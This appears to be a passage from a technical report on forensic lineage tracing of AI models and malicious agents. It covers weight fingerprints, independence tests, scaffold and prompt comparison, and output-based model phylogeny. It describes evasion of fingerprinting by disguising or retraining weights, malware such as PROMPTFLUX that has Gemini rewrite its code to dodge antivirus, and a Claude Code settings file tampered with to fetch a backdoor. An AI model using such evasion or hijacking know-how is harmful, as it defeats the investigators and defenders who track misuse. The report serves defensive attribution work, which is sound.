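Direct comparison also fails after heavier changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, with versions that other people had trained further. The cosine similarity was 0.998 after 5 million tokens of further training, 0.928 after 13 billion and 0.508 after 700 billion. Structured pruning, which shrinks a model by removing whole parts of it, reduced the similarity to 0.02–0.03, about the same as for unrelated models.

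### Layer profiles and spectral fingerprints

Other measures compare broader patterns in the weights instead of individual values. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses singular values. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching it more in some directions than in others, and the singular values are the amounts of stretching. For example, a matrix that multiplies one number by 3 and another by 4 has singular values of 4 and 3. The paper summarizes each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, in this case √(4² + 3²) = 5. Doing this for every layer gives a profile of the model from first layer to last.

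They compare two profiles using Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's average. Take three models with four layers each:

- Original: 10, 12, 15, 11
- Fine-tuned copy: 10.1, 12.2, 14.9, 11.0
- Unrelated model: 14, 11, 14, 9

The original's values average 12, and subtracting that average leaves −2, 0, 3 and −1. The unrelated model's values also average 12, which leaves 2, −1, 2 and −3. The correlation between the two is (−4 + 0 + 6 + 3) / √(14 × 18), or about 0.31, while the fine-tuned copy's correlation with the original is 0.999. If the models have different numbers of layers, the program first stretches the shorter profile to the length of the longer one.

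In tests on published models, every pair with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Models from the same series that differed mainly in size, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored at most 0.930, and models from different developers averaged 0.311. Copies still scored at least 0.999 after 4-bit quantization, merging with another model, or removal of 30% of the weights.

A score very close to 1 is good evidence of a shared base, but middling scores are unreliable. As a check, Chen and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to a copy of every model. The scores of models with a shared base barely changed, but the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, two Google models, fell from 0.617 to 0.029. The "over 110" pairs reported in the abstract are 57 real pairs plus their noisy copies.

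Chen and colleagues also compare the directions in which each matrix stretches most. They take the 256 strongest directions in each model, find the angles between the two sets, and average the cosines of the worst-aligned ones. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0.5 for directions 60 degrees apart. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a dataset gave a score of 0.976, and fine-tuning it on the whole dataset gave 0.889, so the score gives some idea of how much training separates two models. However, quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to four bits gave a score of 0.357, well below the 0.823 for the official chat version of the same model. An investigator would have to rule out quantization before treating a low score as a sign of heavy training.

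A poor choice of profile can lead to false accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that the Chinese company Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had correlated how widely the weights spread within each layer and got 0.927. Huawei denied the claim. Bin Adil and Aamir give the normal range for unrelated models as roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which makes 0.927 look damning. But when Chen and colleagues applied the same method to 27 pairs of unrelated models, five scored above 0.927 and the highest reached 0.956. This does not clear Huawei, but the match is much weaker evidence than it first appeared. It is also a reason for some caution about modelDNA, which uses this profile as one of its four measures. (The others are the cosine, the singular values, and a comparison of some smaller sets of weights.)

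### Comparing what happens inside the models

Investigators with the weight files can also run both models on the same texts. Each layer of a model turns the text into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and several fingerprinting methods compare these representations directly. One of them, REEF, treats a similarity above 0.5 as a sign that two models are related. Tang and colleagues tested it on 672 pairs of unrelated models, and every pair scored above 0.5.

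The problem was partly statistical. With 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per representation, the similarity measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. After the team corrected this, seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another. The same models with random weights averaged only 0.46, so training had apparently made them more alike. This is convergence, similarity that arises independently instead of by descent, and it probably results from training on similar text.

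*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) nevertheless lists REEF as 100% accurate. Both results can be right, because Xu and Sheng tested whether REEF ranked the correct base model first among a fixed list, while Tang and colleagues tested whether it could tell if there was a match at all. The second test matters more for a recovered agent, because its base model may not be on any list.

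The alternative that Tang and colleagues propose is to measure how much each layer changes the representation:

change ratio = |after − before| / |before|

If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 7), the change has a length of 3 and the starting list has a length of 5, so the ratio is 0.6. The fingerprint also includes how this ratio differs from the previous layer's and how far the representation has moved since the start. This "computational trajectory" remained usable after changes that made the cosine useless. The version of Llama-2-7B trained on 700 billion more tokens scored above 0.999, and the pruned versions scored at least 0.88.

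Xu and Sheng derive a fingerprint from a model's safety training. They average the model's representations of harmful requests and of harmless ones, and use the direction from one average to the other. The fingerprint identified the base family of all 76 derived models tested. Similarity to the base was about 0.97 or higher after quantization and 0.67 to 0.79 after merging, but a pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against its relatives. The fingerprint seems an awkward choice for tracing malicious agents, because their operators have a reason to remove the safety training. Similarity fell to about 0.5 in two models with broken safeguards, though this was still higher than for unrelated models, which stayed below 0.1.

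### Working out the odds of a chance match

Similarity scores do not show how often a match would occur by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating this. The units within a layer have no natural order, so if two models were trained from separate random weights, the first unit in one is no more likely to resemble the first unit in the other than any other unit in that layer. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order. Four units can be arranged in 24 orders, so they would line up perfectly by chance one time in 24. For ten units the chance is 1 in 3,628,800, and real layers have thousands of units.

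In the basic version of the test, a program shuffles the units of one model many times and counts how many shuffled versions resemble the other model at least as closely as the real one does:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that do as well) / (1 + total number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles produces as good a match, p is 0.001, the probability that two models with separate random starts would match this well, whatever data their developers used. With this approach, Zhu and colleagues found all 69 related pairs among 21 models. The related models included Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in its original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from Mistral, came from Llama 2-70B.

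A second version of the test does not give an exact probability, but it can compare models with different architectures, part by part. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Investigators might use it the same way on a model assembled from parts of other models.

Comparing weights shows where a model's weights came from, but not which model supplied its training text. A distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, therefore counts as independent of its teacher in these tests, because it inherits none of the teacher's weights. The score of 0.999 that Chen and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is consistent with this, because they compared it with the Qwen model whose weights it started from, not with its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

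### False matches

These methods made very few errors in their own tests:

| Study | Tested on | Related models missed | False matches | Heaviest changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs | 0 | 0 | Long further training |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 pairs with a shared base, 37 without | 0 | 0, with a cutoff between 0.930 and 0.997 | 4-bit quantization, 30% pruning |
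| Tang and colleagues | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | 0 | 0 | 700 billion tokens of training, structured pruning |
| Zhu and colleagues | 69 related and 141 unrelated pairs | 0 | Depends on the chosen p | 750 billion tokens of training |
| Xu and Sheng | 76 derived models, 8 unrelated models | 0 | 0 | Merging |

The tests are too small to show that false matches are rare enough for a large search. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, comparing one recovered file with the 37 base models in modelDNA's database would produce about one false match on average. The trajectory study has more pairs, 672, but they involve only seven model families, so the same few comparisons recur with small variations.

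Bin Adil and Aamir also left two difficult models out of their score. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match for it. The other was a quantized copy in a format that the tool can't fully read. For that copy, modelDNA ranked the true parent first but gave no verdict.

### Which model came first

As with malware, similarity scores alone do not show which of two models descends from the other. modelDNA avoids this problem by comparing each suspect model only with a list of possible ancestors.

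Published records sometimes show which model another was derived from, but many are missing. Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name the parent model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports that over 60% of the models there lacked information about their heritage. Uploaders' claims can also be misleading. In 2024, the Llama3-V project turned out to have copied much of its model from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

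Horwitz and colleagues try to infer direction from outliers among the weights. They observed that general training increases the number of unusually large or small weights and that specialized fine-tuning reduces it. Their measure is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

The kurtosis of a model's weights is the average of (w − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (w − μ)², where w is a weight and μ is the average weight. A model with the eight weights −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 has a kurtosis of 20.25/2.25² = 4. A model with the weights −2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 has a kurtosis of 4.25/1.25² = 2.72. If one of these models is a fine-tuned version of the other, the first is more likely to be the parent because its kurtosis is higher.

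For general training the rule is reversed, so investigators have to know which kind of training took place before they can use it. Horwitz and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable, since people generally know whether a model is general or specialized. It is less reasonable for an unlabeled file from a hijacked server.

To draw a whole tree, the method also measures the distance between the weights of each pair of models, averaged over the layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models. An algorithm then looks for the tree with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for each arrow whose direction disagrees with the kurtosis.

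*Neural Phylogeny* (Yu and Wang, 2025) uses an even simpler clue. The overall size of a model's weights tends to grow during training, so the method picks the model with the smaller weights as the parent. This was right for 95% to 97% of pairs of Stable Diffusion image models and 89% of Llama 2 pairs, but only 58% of Llama 3 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A neural network trained to recognize parents did better, scoring 92% for Llama 2 and 80% for Llama 3. But it was trained on known families, and investigators may not have any for an obscure model. In a test on image classifiers, its accuracy also fell from 88% for parent and child to 74% when three rounds of fine-tuning separated the models.

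Investigators can avoid much of this difficulty if both recovered models come from a known public one. For three models, Horwitz and colleagues link the closest pairs and then choose a root. If the public model is the root, investigators do not need a measure of direction. Suppose model A is at a distance of 3 from the public model, B is at 5, and A and B are 4 apart. The shortest links run from the public model to A and from A to B, so B probably came from A. If B were instead 4 from the public model and 5 from A, the two would look like separate offshoots of the public model.

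This is a form of outgroup rooting. As with malware, the real parent may be missing from the collection, in which case A could be a sibling of B.

### Merged models

Both of these tree methods assume that every model has one parent, but many have several. People often merge models by averaging the weights of different fine-tuned versions of one base. A lineage diagram then needs an arrow from each parent to the merged model, which turns the tree into a network. The same thing happens when malware authors copy code between families.

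Bin Adil and Aamir showed that it is often possible to work out how a merged model was made from its parents. If the merged model is a weighted average of its parents, any sample of its weights is the same weighted average of the corresponding samples from the parents. But the parents are so similar, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, that solving for the proportions directly gives mostly noise. Subtracting the weights of their shared base model first fixes this.

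Suppose the base model has weights (10, 10), parent A has (12, 10), parent B has (10, 14), and the merged model has (11.2, 11.6). Subtracting the base leaves (2, 0) for A, (0, 4) for B and (1.2, 1.6) for the merged model. The only mixture that matches the merged model is 60% of A and 40% of B.

Monarch-7B is a real merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the calculation gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labeled the result ambiguous because adding more parents removed only 22% of the error left by the best single parent, and the tool requires at least 30% to call a model a merge. A merged model with some later fine-tuning typically reaches only about 40%, while a fine-tuned model that is not a merge can reach 25% by chance.

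The method also depends on having the right models on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned version of Monarch-7B, and when the list included Monarch, the calculation correctly assigned it 100%. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, one of them received 44%, although nobody had mixed it in directly. An investigator with an incomplete collection of models could easily mistake such a figure for the proportion of that ancestor used in a merge.

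### Deliberate alteration

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can easily defeat the simpler measures without changing what the model does. In one test by Tang and colleagues, the cosine between a model and a disguised copy fell below 0.1. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues would probably also miss the connection to such a copy, although it should not produce a false match. Zhu and colleagues' second test, the singular values, and the trajectory fingerprint are all more resistant to this kind of disguise.

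A more determined adversary could retrain the model to defeat a particular fingerprint. Tang and colleagues tried this against their own method on two models. The similarity fell almost to −1 on texts the attacker knew but stayed above the cutoff of 0.5 on texts the attacker had not seen. Investigators who use such a method should therefore keep their test texts secret.

Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that modelDNA would withstand retraining on that scale, and they note that other researchers have broken fingerprints that had seemed robust. They recommend using several unrelated measures, partly because a disagreement between them can be a clue. For example, if the singular values match but the weights do not, someone may have disguised the model.

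### From the same weights to the same population

Even when two models certainly match, the agents running them may be unconnected, because unrelated operators download the same public models. A match is stronger evidence of a connection when fewer unrelated operators would have that model. Investigators can express the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the agents are connected divided by the probability if they are not.

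Suppose connected agents always use the same model and 30% of unrelated agents use the most popular open-weight model. A match on that model has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3. If only one unrelated agent in 1,000 uses a particular private fine-tuned model, a match on that model has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the investigators had put the chance of a connection at 1% beforehand, a match on the popular model would raise it to about 3%, and a match on the private one would raise it to about 91%.

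Ordinary similarity scores can hide this difference, because two fine-tuned versions of the same base usually have a cosine close to 1 even if their makers are unrelated. As with merged models, subtracting the public base leaves only the changes to compare. In the four-weight example, fine-tuning changed the original by (0, 0, 0.03, −0.04). If someone else's fine-tuning changed it by (0.04, 0.03, 0, 0), the two resulting models would have a cosine of 0.994, but the two sets of changes would have a cosine of 0. Bin Adil and Aamir found that changes from different training runs usually have a cosine close to 0. If the changes in two recovered models match closely, both models probably include the same piece of training.

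That training may still be public. Both operators could have started from the same fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, in which case investigators should subtract that model instead. It may be difficult to find, because Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, many with no record of their parent models. modelDNA takes about two minutes per model, so one machine would need 11 years to fingerprint them all. Searching only models of the right shape would save most of that time, but failing to find a public copy would not prove that the training was private.

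Private models can also spread beyond their original owners. Miqu-70B leaked, and operators could buy, steal or share a fine-tuned model as they do malware. If two agents use the same private model, that is strong evidence of a common source, but weaker evidence that the same person is behind both agents or that they belong to the same population.

Mismatched weights at two sites do not prove that the agents belong to separate populations, because an operator or an agent can switch to an unrelated model. This may have happened between the March and June sightings.

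## Comparing recovered prompts and scaffolds

The March and June agents run unrelated models, so whatever connects them has to be in their prompts and scaffolds. These are ordinary text and code, so investigators can compare them using existing methods for finding copied documents and software. Those methods work well when the edits are small, but much worse when a language model has rewritten the whole scaffold. They can also falsely match scaffolds that the same model wrote for unrelated people.

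### What investigators recover

Criminals sometimes leave these files exposed. In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found an open server that somebody was using to collect stolen passwords and keys. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), its contents included AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and a directory called "memory". Shortly after Google detected the server, the open directory became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, so an investigator who arrived later might have found no agent files.

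Some recovered text must be decoded before it can be compared. LAMEHUG is malware that uses a language model to generate the commands it runs. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a variant that stores its prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. The encoded prompt looks unrelated to its plain-text version until someone decodes it.

### Overlapping word sequences

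For prompts and notes, the usual pieces are overlapping runs of words, which work like the n-grams that malware analysts take from programs. Suppose the March and June prompts contain these sentences:

- **March:** Log every server in lantern.md and never contact the same server twice.
- **June:** Log every server in lantern.md and never probe the same server twice.

Each sentence has 12 words and so contains ten runs of three words. Changing "contact" to "probe" alters the three runs containing it and leaves the other seven, such as "server in lantern.md", unchanged. The two sentences have 10 + 10 − 7 = 13 distinct runs between them, so their Jaccard similarity (shared pieces divided by all distinct pieces) is 7/13, or 0.54. The score is this low only because the text is so short. In a 1,000-word prompt, the same edit would leave 995 of 998 runs intact, giving a similarity of 0.994.

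MinHash is a shortcut for comparing large numbers of documents. A program uses a hash function to give every run of words an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number from each document. Each of the 13 runs in the example is equally likely to get the smallest number overall. If one of the seven shared runs gets it, both sentences have the same minimum, so the chance of a match is 7/13, which is their Jaccard similarity. With 200 different hash functions, about 108 of the minimums would match, and the fraction that match would typically differ from the true similarity by about 0.035. Each document is reduced to 200 numbers, whatever its length, which is worth doing when searching a hundred thousand public prompts but not when comparing two recovered ones.

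The choice of similarity cutoff matters more than the use of MinHash as a shortcut. *SkillCenter* (2026), a study of a large library of agent instructions, counts two documents as near-duplicates if their MinHash similarity is at least 0.8. The March and June sentences would fall below that cutoff.

Memory notes need slightly different treatment because agents mostly add to them. If the June notes contain everything in the March notes plus three months of new entries, the Jaccard similarity may be low, but the containment (the share of the smaller file that also appears in the larger one) is 100%. Notes could also show when two copies of an agent separated. If both files are identical up to an entry from 14 May and differ after it, the copies probably split around that date. This inference is based on how the files work and would fail if an agent condensed its old notes or somebody edited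 them.

### Code and settings

Word runs also work on scaffold code, but renaming a variable breaks every run that includes it. Comparing syntax trees, as Li and colleagues did with Deckard, avoids this because only the grammatical structure has to match. Consider these two lines:

- if count > limit: stop()
- if n > maximum: halt()

The two pieces of code share only the word "if", but their syntax trees are the same: a condition that compares two names, followed by a call to a function with no arguments. Many unrelated programs contain a tree this short, so a match is evidence of shared lineage only when the trees are large. Prompts and notes have no comparable structure, because the same instruction can take many grammatical forms.

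Configuration files are easier to compare because a program can read each one as a set of setting-value pairs, ignoring their order. Suppose two agents have the same temperature of 0.2, limit of 40 steps and wait of 47 seconds after an error, but different model names. The two files contain five distinct pairs and share three of them, so their similarity is 0.6.

However, agents may share a setting because an outsider put it there. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes an attack in which suspected North Korean hackers altered the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on victims' machines so that starting the agent downloaded a backdoor. Two agents with that altered setting may have nothing in common except the attacker.

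### Hunting for malware that calls language models

The closest existing practice is searching for malware that queries a language model while it runs. Such malware usually contains the prompts it sends and a key to the model provider's API. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, searched for both.

In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe a year-long search of VirusTotal for programs containing API keys. The team used YARA rules, which search files for particular strings. These rules can detect the keys because each provider's keys have a recognizable format, and OpenAI's include a fixed identifier. The search found over 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of the samples were harmless programs whose developers had left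 a key in by mistake.

The team also searched program files for text structured like a prompt, and used a small language model to judge whether each prompt had a malicious purpose. They found MalTerminal, a previously unknown Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* adds that concentrating on samples with several keys helped, since malware authors include spares. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal was found with Python scripts that did the same thing, and that there was no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

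SentinelLABS was looking for a type of malware and did not try to trace lineage. Still, its counts suggest that most keys appeared in only one or two samples, so it would be unusual for two samples to share a key.

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025) described five malware families with built-in AI features, three of which hackers had used in real operations. One of the three was PROMPTSTEAL, Google's name for LAMEHUG. Its two published prompts are for different tasks, describing the computer and copying the victim's documents, but both include the folder path C:\Programdata\info and an instruction to answer "without markdown". Google also connected later samples to PROMPTSTEAL, although they had new obfuscation and contacted the control server differently.

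HONESTCUE is malware that asks Google's Gemini model to write part of its code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) attributes it to one person or a small group, based partly on lineage: the many samples differed by small successive changes, and a single VirusTotal user had submitted them. Two of the prompts ask for a C# program with a class called "Stage2". One program saves a downloaded file to disk before running it, and the other runs it directly in memory. Neither prompt looks malicious on its own, so a search for malicious intent might miss both, but a search for their shared wording would find them.

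The same edition covers COINBAIT, a kit for building fake cryptocurrency login pages. Its log messages all begin with the same odd prefix, which the analysts call a unique fingerprint for the code. But they saw some evidence that several unrelated criminals used COINBAIT as a service. If so, the prefix identifies the kit but not the person using it. These cases show how analysts reason, but Google published no sample counts for the families and no error rates for its attributions, so readers can't tell how often the attributions are right.

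### The details that carry most information

As with model weights, rare details are the most informative. A common rarity score is log₂(N/n), where N is the number of documents in a collection and n is the number that contain the detail. In a collection of 10,000 agent files, a stock phrase that appears in 6,000 scores 0.7, while a misspelt variable name that appears in two scores 12.3. Scores for details that sit next to each other in a file should not simply be added up, because somebody may have copied the details all at once.

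Shared mistakes are as useful for linking samples here as they are in malware source code. One variant of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Gemini to disguise its own code, has a function called "Thinging" where another has "Thinking Robot". If "Thinging" appeared in an unfamiliar sample, analysts would have good reason to suspect a connection.

Leftovers can also show the direction of descent, which similarity scores cannot. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two packages of instructions for testing websites. The second package's author had removed all 26 blocks of code and replaced the main text with links to 24 smaller files, but the metadata still named the original author, "zebbern". A reference to a missing function would be a similar clue, since it suggests that an older version had the function.

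An unusual tool definition can also help show that two agents are related. A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, purpose and required inputs. Many agents have a tool for reading web pages, but few would have one called "ask_neighbor" with a default wait of 47 seconds. Tool names are easy to change, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that two agents are unrelated.

Two people will never generate the same embedded key by chance, but they can use the same stolen one, so a matching key doesn't prove that two agents have the same operator. Google's analysts think PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and they describe a black market in them. Keys are also easy to replace. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, can change its Gemini keys remotely without reinstalling it. The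 prompt's main instructions are built into the program, so in this case they would be a more lasting marker than the key. The same edition describes hackers who pool many model accounts behind one relay, so an investigator might find different keys in agents run by one operator, or the same relay address in agents run by several.

Comments in code often survive because they do not affect how it runs. Google found Russian-language comments in exploit_agent, a scaffold for finding and exploiting software flaws. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* says the comments suggested a Russian-speaking developer, operator or both. This caution is appropriate because an operator can run a scaffold without having written any of it.

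### Public frameworks and copied skills

Shared code from a public framework is weak evidence of common lineage, even when there is a lot of it. Hindustan Times names four offensive frameworks that hackers were using or testing in 2026: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Two agents built on PentAGI could share thousands of lines and have no other connection. Investigators should exclude that code first, as they would library code in malware. Templates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In *SkillCenter*, the near-duplicate check matched two sets of instructions based on unrelated scientific articles because both sets included the same automatically generated code for extracting figures.

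Agent skills are often copied. A skill is a package of instructions, usually with some code, that gives an agent a particular ability, and people share skills in public marketplaces. Zhu, Guo and colleagues compared 137,470 skills. They found 20,016 redundant exact copies, and 66.8% of all skills resembled at least one other closely enough to count as a copy. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. A shared public skill is therefore weak evidence that the same person runs two agents.

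The larger figures need some caution. Joining every skill to its matches, and those to their own matches, produced one cluster of 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection. So many skills are unlikely to descend from a single original. Such chains form easily, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C even when A and C have almost nothing in common. The count of exact copies does not have this problem.

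Names are no better as a guide. *Agent Skills* (2026) found that 46.3% of the skills it examined shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, but these did not reliably separate copies from skills on related subjects.

### When a model rewrites the text

A language model can replace nearly every word of a prompt without changing the task. It might turn the March sentence into "Record all machines in lantern.md; do not approach any machine more than once." This version shares no three-word run with the original, so its similarity is 0. The only obvious trace is the file name, which remains because other parts of the agent use it to find the file.

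One variant of the PROMPTFLUX malware has instructions for Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour to get past antivirus software. But the instructions also require each new version to keep the original decoy program, the API key and the code that does the rewriting, so an analyst could still connect the versions by looking for those three parts. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing, so nobody has shown that this method would work over many generations in the wild.

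Zhu, Guo and colleagues tested how heavy rewriting affects copy detection, using 300 pairs of skills, half of them real or artificial copies. MinHash found 94% of the partly edited copies, but only 19% of those with the same purpose and substantially different content. TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words, found 67% of this harder group. The team's own tool, which compares settings, prose and code separately and then combines the results, found 81%, though this fell to about 75% when they enlarged the test. The harder group also includes skills whose code the researchers had stripped out, so the 19% doesn't reflect machine rewriting alone.

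*SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested machine rewriting on its own and added a functional comparison. It used a language model to convert each skill into a graph of its operations. For a skill that fills in PDF forms, the graph might show a request to complete a form leading to inspecting it, then extracting its fields. The graph records the order of the steps, the conditions for starting, and the tools and files involved, but leaves out specific names. A conventional program then compares the graphs, giving the most weight (40%) to the order and structure of the steps.

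Scores for wording, code and operations are not directly comparable, so SkillTrace divides each by its own threshold. The thresholds are 0.172 for wording, 0.139 for code and 0.406 for operations. Only 5% of independently written skills with the same purpose exceeded each threshold. For example, a pair that scores 0.10, 0.05 and 0.61 has ratios of 0.58, 0.36 and 1.50. SkillTrace flags the pair because the highest ratio is at least 1, and reports that the match is in the operations.

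The table gives the percentage of pairs that each comparison flagged. Whole-package overlap means ordinary Jaccard similarity on the complete skill.

| Type of pair | Whole-package overlap | Wording | Code | Operations | Any of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code kept, text rewritten | 92% | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text kept, code replaced | 74% | 88% | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| Moved to another format | 45% | 62% | 23% | 43% | 72% |
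| Fully rewritten by a model | 32% | 31% | 24% | 73% | 78% |
| Independent, same purpose | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Written by a model from a description | 7% | 7% | 0% | 10% | 12% |

Comparing operations recovered most of the fully rewritten skills, which the other measures mostly missed. It was less useful than comparing wording for skills moved to another format. Investigators therefore have a reason to run all three comparisons and keep the results separate.

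Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that disguising wording, code and operations together would take nearly as much work as building a new skill. That may deter someone who copies skills to sell them, but it is less likely to deter an operator who already has a capable model and can easily have it write a new scaffold. A rewrite would also tend to correct the misspelt variable name, so the June scaffold could have descended from the March one even if it had lacked the misspelling.

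### When unrelated code looks alike

The opposite error is to infer descent when two scripts were merely written with the same coding model. Model-written code has recognizable features. In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that a model had probably helped to write an attack script, partly because the script contained lengthy teaching comments, detailed help menus and an invented severity score for the flaw. Another malware family, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times to look harmless. Features like these are evidence that someone used a model, but poor evidence that two scripts have the same author, because anyone using that model might get them.

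Investigators could estimate how weakly a shared feature indicates common descent by giving the suspected model similar requests many times and counting how often the feature appears. If 40% of the resulting scripts had the same style of help menu, finding it in two scaffolds would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. A shared misspelt variable name would probably have a much higher ratio, since models rarely misspell words.

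The last row of the SkillTrace table comes closest to measuring convergence. The researchers gave a model only the description of an existing skill, had it write a new one, and compared the two. SkillTrace flagged 12% of these pairs, compared with 78% of the skills that a model had rewritten from the original text. A match is therefore about 6.5 times as likely if one skill is a rewritten copy of the other than if it was written from a description alone. If investigators initially thought the chance of copying was 1%, a match would raise it to only about 6%. Matching code was rarer but stronger evidence of copying, since it flagged 24% of the rewritten skills and none of those written from a description.

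The true rate of convergence between agents could be higher than 12%. This test compared a model's work with an existing marketplace skill. Two operators who give the same model similar requests might get more similar results, which Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test. The same row also shows a gap in the method. If someone described the March agent to a model in a paragraph and had it build the June agent from that description, the June agent would inherit the design, but the comparison would most likely not detect it.

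Simple programs are especially likely to perform similar operations, because there is often only one sensible order of steps. When Chen, Wang and colleagues searched 36,446 public skills for copies, they did not use operations to select candidate pairs, because unrelated skills that converted documents or called the same online service looked too similar. Functional comparison is more useful once other evidence has narrowed the candidates to a few agents.

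Investigators who have both scaffolds could also run them in isolation, feed each the same prepared model replies, and record which tools they call, what they save and how they respond to errors. Using identical replies would remove the effect of the different models, and the test could reveal a shared quirk, such as the 47-second wait, that survived a rewrite. The skill studies compared files without running them, so it is unknown how often unrelated scaffolds would match in such a test.

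## Identifying agents from their behaviour alone

Investigators will often have no files to compare. An agent may send scam messages, browse websites or submit code while its model runs behind a proprietary API and its prompt and scaffold sit on a server that nobody has found. Investigators then have only what the agent writes and does. In tests, this has usually been enough to pick the right model from a short list. Results are worse when the right model may not be on the list, and often worse still when someone puts the same model in a different scaffold.

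An agent's behavior depends on its model, prompt, scaffold, memory and task. When two agents behave alike, investigators have to work out which of these the agents share.

### A family tree from model outputs

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from population genetics. Biologists estimate how closely two populations are related by choosing some genes and comparing how common each variant, or allele, is in each population. In PhyloLM, the populations are language models, the genes are fixed text openings, and the alleles are the tokens that follow.

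To make the openings, a program takes lines from solutions in two public test sets, one of mathematics and one of code, and cuts each line off somewhere between the 20th and 100th characters. An opening is useful if models complete it somewhat differently. "May the force be with" would be useless because every model would add "you". The program gives each model the same 128 openings, 32 times each, and records how often each continuation appears. Since models divide text into tokens differently, the program can compare the first four characters of the continuations instead of the first token.

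The similarity of two models is the overlap between their probabilities, scaled so that identical models get 1:

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

Here P₁(a|g) is the probability that the first model produces allele a after opening g, and each sum covers every allele of every opening. The distance between the models is −log S.

Suppose there is only one opening, which the first model continues with "equal" 80% of the time and "less" 20% of the time. For the second model the figures are 60% and 40%. Then:

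S = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / √((0.8² + 0.2²) × (0.6² + 0.4²)) = 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.94

The distance is about 0.06, so the models look very similar. If we add a second opening, after which one model always writes one word and the other always writes a different word, the top of the fraction stays the same and each sum on the bottom grows by 1. S then falls to 0.35, and the distance rises to about 1.05.

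The program then builds a tree from the distances by neighbor-joining, the algorithm that Amalan and colleagues used for malware. Yax and colleagues tried this on 111 open and 45 closed models. The trees mostly grouped models into their known families, with clear clusters for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom. In a stricter test on five Mistral descendants with published histories, the tree had the right shape. With the code openings, the shape was still right, but the root was in the wrong place.

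However, the larger trees also put OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although different developers made them. The likely reason is that each developer used a version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as training data. Models trained on similar text tend to continue text in similar ways, so a short distance can reflect shared training data rather than descent. The similarities also predicted about half of the variation in benchmark scores, so they seem to depend partly on what a model can do.

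As in the trees by Amalan and colleagues, every model sits at a tip, so Mistral 7B appears alongside its own descendants.

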